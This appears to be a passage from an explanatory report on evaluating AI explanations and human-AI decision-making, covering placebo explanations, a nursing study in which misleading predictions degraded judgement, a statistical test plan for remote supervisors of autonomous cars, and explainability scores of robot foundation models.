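Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared these kinds of test directly in 2020. They found that people's results on a simplified task, predicting the AI's decision from its explanation, did not predict how well they did when making the decisions themselves. Their ratings of trust and preference did not predict their performance either, even when they gave the ratings after doing the real task. Similarly, in the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, the written explanations that participants liked best led to the most overreliance.

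People may also like an explanation just because they were given one. To test this, researchers can use a placebo explanation, which looks real but contains no useful information about the case. The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who asked people at a photocopier to let somebody else go first. When the request was to copy five pages, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if they heard that the person was in a rush, and 93% if they heard the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

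When the request was for 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference (24% agreed with or without it), while the real one raised agreement to 42%. People seem to think harder about a reason when agreeing is more inconvenient. A supervisor who knows that a wrong approval could kill somebody might therefore think harder about an explanation, but after a hundred routine approvals the next one may feel as minor as the five-page request.

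Placebos also affect how people rate AI systems. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested a food recommendation program on 30 people and found that placebo explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that more recent studies by Shymanski and others found people were equally satisfied with placebo explanations and ones they could act on.

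Lukassen and colleagues also ran their own placebo experiment. A program forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and language models turned the SHAP scores for each forecast into a short text. In an earlier study, such texts had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence and plausibility. The researchers then asked language models to judge the size of each forecast's error. The placebo was a text about a different week.

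| Text shown | Correct judgements | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| About this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| About a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The real text significantly raised confidence, and the placebo raised it almost as much, though that increase fell just short of significance.

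In another experiment, the researchers altered the forecasting program's inputs so that past electricity use looked too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without a text but only 15% with one, probably because the text described the false inputs as if they made sense. For ordinary forecasts, the judges were right 98% of the time with a text and 95% without one, so a test that used only ordinary forecasts would have missed the harm.

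GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the texts and also judged them, so these results aren't direct evidence about people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect people would be misled even more easily, but say only a study with people can settle it. Their design is still worth copying because it includes both a placebo and cases where the program fails.

### Nurses with a misleading prediction

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University ran a much larger test with people, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

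Every case came with a chart of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four conditions:

- no help from AI
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations on the chart that highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

The three researchers report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) gives rounder figures of 50% to 60% better and over 100% worse. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

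A loss of more than 100% would be impossible if the researchers had counted correct answers. Instead, they compared the change in people's concern with how well people told the two kinds of patient apart without AI:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\text{change in concern, in the right direction}}{\text{gap in concern between emergencies and other patients, without AI}}$$

Suppose participants without AI give emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and other patients an average of 3, a gap of 4. If a correct prediction raises their concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 9.4, the gain is 2.4 ÷ 4, or 60%. If a misleading prediction lowers it from 7 to 2.6, the loss is 4.4 ÷ 4, or 110%. A loss above 100% means the prediction reversed their judgement, leaving them less worried about an emergency patient than they would normally be about someone who is not in danger.

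The algorithm struggled with some cases that people found easy on their own. When a misleading prediction came with an easy case, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa, even though they had the vital signs in front of them. In one condition, they also had annotations that did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that it overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

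Morey and colleagues suggest that the AI's prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. They do not think participants were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI. If people accept wrong advice because checking takes too much effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, an explanation that is easier to check should help. But if the advice changes how people interpret the evidence, they may look at the right data and still reach the wrong conclusion. It might then be better to have them make their own assessment before they see the AI's.

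The experiment included only ten patients, so the results for the most misleading predictions must depend on very few cases. Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would do, although the researchers report that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes. The annotations pointed to relevant data but did not show how the algorithm had reached its percentage, so a different kind of explanation might work better.

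### Two requirements

Morey and colleagues conclude from this work that tests must measure people and AI together, because neither the algorithm's accuracy nor the nurses' unaided performance would have predicted the result. They also conclude that tests must include difficult cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly, and report the results for each group of cases separately.

An average can hide dangerous failures. If 95 of 100 predictions improved judgement by 60% and the other five made it 110% worse, the average improvement would be 51.5%. A hospital that saw only this average would probably buy the system, even though its staff would misjudge five patients in every hundred.

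The researchers also warn against simply correcting each failure a test reveals, because every test misses some failures and a correction can introduce new ones. In AI Frontiers, they argue that evaluations should focus on helping people recognise and recover from unexpected failures. A developer who changes a display after a failed test should therefore retest it with failures the original test did not include.

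### A test plan for one display

The same principles can guide a test of the remote supervisor's display, which draws the car's planned path on the camera picture and outlines the objects the car has detected. The test would measure whether the display helps supervisors reject a path that would hit somebody, such as a man with a handcart whom the car has not detected. The numbers in this test plan are illustrative.

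| Part of the test | Choice |
| --- | --- |
| Users | Trained supervisors who have not seen the test scenes |
| Displays | Camera picture only, with no plan; plan only; plan with outlines; plan with a placebo |
| Dangerous plans | One in each session of 40, without warning |
| Time pressure | The same limit as in service, for example 10 seconds, with other cars waiting for an answer |
| Main outcome | Share of dangerous plans that supervisors approve |
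| Other outcomes | Share of safe plans they reject, decision time, and whether the simulated car stays clear of the person |
| Pass criterion | With 95% confidence, supervisors approve no more than 1% of dangerous plans, and they reject no more than 5% of safe ones |

Comparing the displays shows what causes any improvement. Supervisors who see only the camera picture decide for themselves whether it is safe to pass the van, so their results show how many dangers people notice without advice. The placebo could be a panel that lists what the software checks on every trip. If supervisors with this panel do as well as those with outlines, the outlines add nothing. If they do worse than supervisors who see only the plan, the extra detail distracts them.

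Each supervisor should use only one display, because someone who has just caught a dangerous plan will be more alert for the next one. Kayser and colleagues had each participant use all four systems, and tried to limit such effects by varying the order, adding breaks and presenting each system as a different AI model. Those measures are reasonable when 30% of the suggestions are wrong, but they would not keep a display's single dangerous plan surprising to a supervisor who had already seen one on another display.

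Surprise matters because dangerous plans should be very rare in service. Even one in 40 is unrealistically frequent, so the test probably overestimates how many dangerous plans supervisors would catch on the road. Matching the real rate would require thousands of safe plans for every dangerous one.

The dangerous plans should come from real failures of the car's software where possible. They should include cases where the person has no outline, and cases where the outline is correct but the path passes too close or the car expects the person to stand still. A test with only missing outlines would favour this display, and in the X-ray experiment the explanations that misled people were mostly correct but accompanied wrong suggestions.

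The company has to set the pass criterion before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the display meets. Without the limit on rejecting safe plans, a display could pass even if supervisors rejected every plan and the cars never got past a van. Kayser and colleagues similarly registered their study in advance, and they used pilot studies to estimate how many participants they needed.

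The 1% limit should be based on the risk on the road. Suppose the cars ask for approval 1,000 times a day and one plan in 1,000 would hit somebody. Supervisors would see 365 dangerous plans a year, and if they approved 1% of them, three or four would get through. That is too many if nothing else protects people on the road. If an independent emergency brake prevented 95% of those collisions, there would be about one every five or six years, and the company would still have to justify that.

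### How many dangerous plans are enough?

The earlier formula for passing independent tests, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance that supervisors who approve a share *p* of dangerous plans approve none in *n* trials. With 300 trials, this chance falls to 5% when:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

If supervisors approve none of 300 dangerous plans, the company can be 95% confident that the true approval rate for such plans is below about 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so no approvals in 30 trials would only show that the rate is below about 10%.

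Even one mistake changes the number of trials needed. The table shows how many trials the company must plan from the start to show a mistake rate of no more than 1%, depending on how many mistakes it will allow.

| Dangerous plans approved | Trials needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Even a good display can fail the smallest test, which requires 300 trials without a mistake. If the true mistake rate is 0.5%, the chance of passing is only 22%, so a company that expects such a rate should plan a larger test. The company must also report every attempt, because repeating the test raises the chance of passing by luck. A display with a true mistake rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five.

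Participants in earlier experiments fell far short of this standard. At the error rates they showed, the students choosing between uninhabited vehicles would make about 80 mistakes in 300 trials, and the drivers facing silent failures would make about 45. Trained supervisors with a better display might do much better, but it isn't safe to assume they will reach a 1% error rate.

### Why repeated trials count for less

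Three hundred trained supervisors may be hard to find, since even Waymo had only about 70 remote agents on duty at a time in early 2026. Giving 30 supervisors ten dangerous plans each would also produce 300 trials, but they would not be independent, because each supervisor's habit of checking or ignoring the outlines would affect all ten of their results.

Suppose one supervisor in 20 never looks at the outlines and approves every dangerous plan. The true rate of mistaken approvals is then at least 5%. A group of 30 has a 21% chance of including no such supervisor, and the test could then show no mistakes, however many plans each person reviewed. A group of 300 is almost certain to include at least one.

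Statisticians often allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of trials per person, and *ρ* measures how similar each person's results are across trials. *ρ* is 0 if one person's results are no more alike than results from different people, and 1 if each person always does the same thing. The table shows the approximate upper limit when nobody approves a dangerous plan in 300 trials.

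| Supervisors | Dangerous plans each | *ρ* | Effective trials | 95% upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 | – | 300 | 1.0% |
| 75 | 4 | 0.2 | 188 | 1.6% |
| 30 | 10 | 0.2 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 30 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 30 | 0.2 | 44 | 6.6% |

If nobody makes a mistake, the results can't be used to estimate *ρ*, so the company needs an estimate from earlier experiments. Without one, a cautious assessor would assume that *ρ* is 1 and count people instead of trials. Repetition also removes the surprise, because supervisors who have seen three dangerous plans will expect a fourth.

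The same problem applies to scenes. If all 300 supervisors see the same man beside the same van, the result is weak evidence about other scenes. The nurse study had 462 participants but only ten patients. Kayser and colleagues used 80 X-rays, and their statistical analysis accounted for differences in participants' skill and in the difficulty of the images. The best design for the supervisors would use a different dangerous plan in every trial.

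### How robot models score on published criteria

Developers of robot models rarely report this kind of evidence. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 models that can control robots handling objects, using 149 criteria drawn from the literature on industrial robots. Robotic foundation models are large models that can adapt to many tasks or machines with little extra engineering, and they include many of the vision-language-action models that write out their reasoning. The criteria cover 11 areas, one of which is explainability and trust. The table shows five of these areas.

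| Area | Models that meet at least one criterion | Average share of criteria met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptability and flexibility | 75.6% | 8.9% |
| Explainability and trust | 21.9% | 1.7% |
| Interaction and collaboration with people | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Real-time performance | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Safety and compliance | 3.4% | 0.3% |

GraphCoT-VLA scored highest on explainability and trust, meeting 21% of the criteria in that area. Gemini Robotics 1.5 scored highest overall, meeting 12% of all 149 criteria and 7% of those for explainability and trust.

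Even the 21.9% figure overstates how common explainability is. Of the 71 models it represents, 63 met a criterion about benchmark results and feedback on unfamiliar inputs, and only eight qualified without it.

These scores are probably too low, because they depend on what each paper reports. The language model GPT-5.1 checked each paper against one criterion at a time and was instructed to answer "no" unless the evidence was clear. Kube and colleagues compared its answers with an expert's for three models, and the two agreed on 96.6% of decisions. But GPT-5.1 missed seven of the 31 criteria that the expert considered met. Only one of those 31 concerned explainability and trust, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about how accurate the scores are in that area.

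A higher score would not show that operators make safer decisions either. The criteria can help a factory decide which robot models to consider, but the factory would still need to test how often its own staff stop a dangerous movement.
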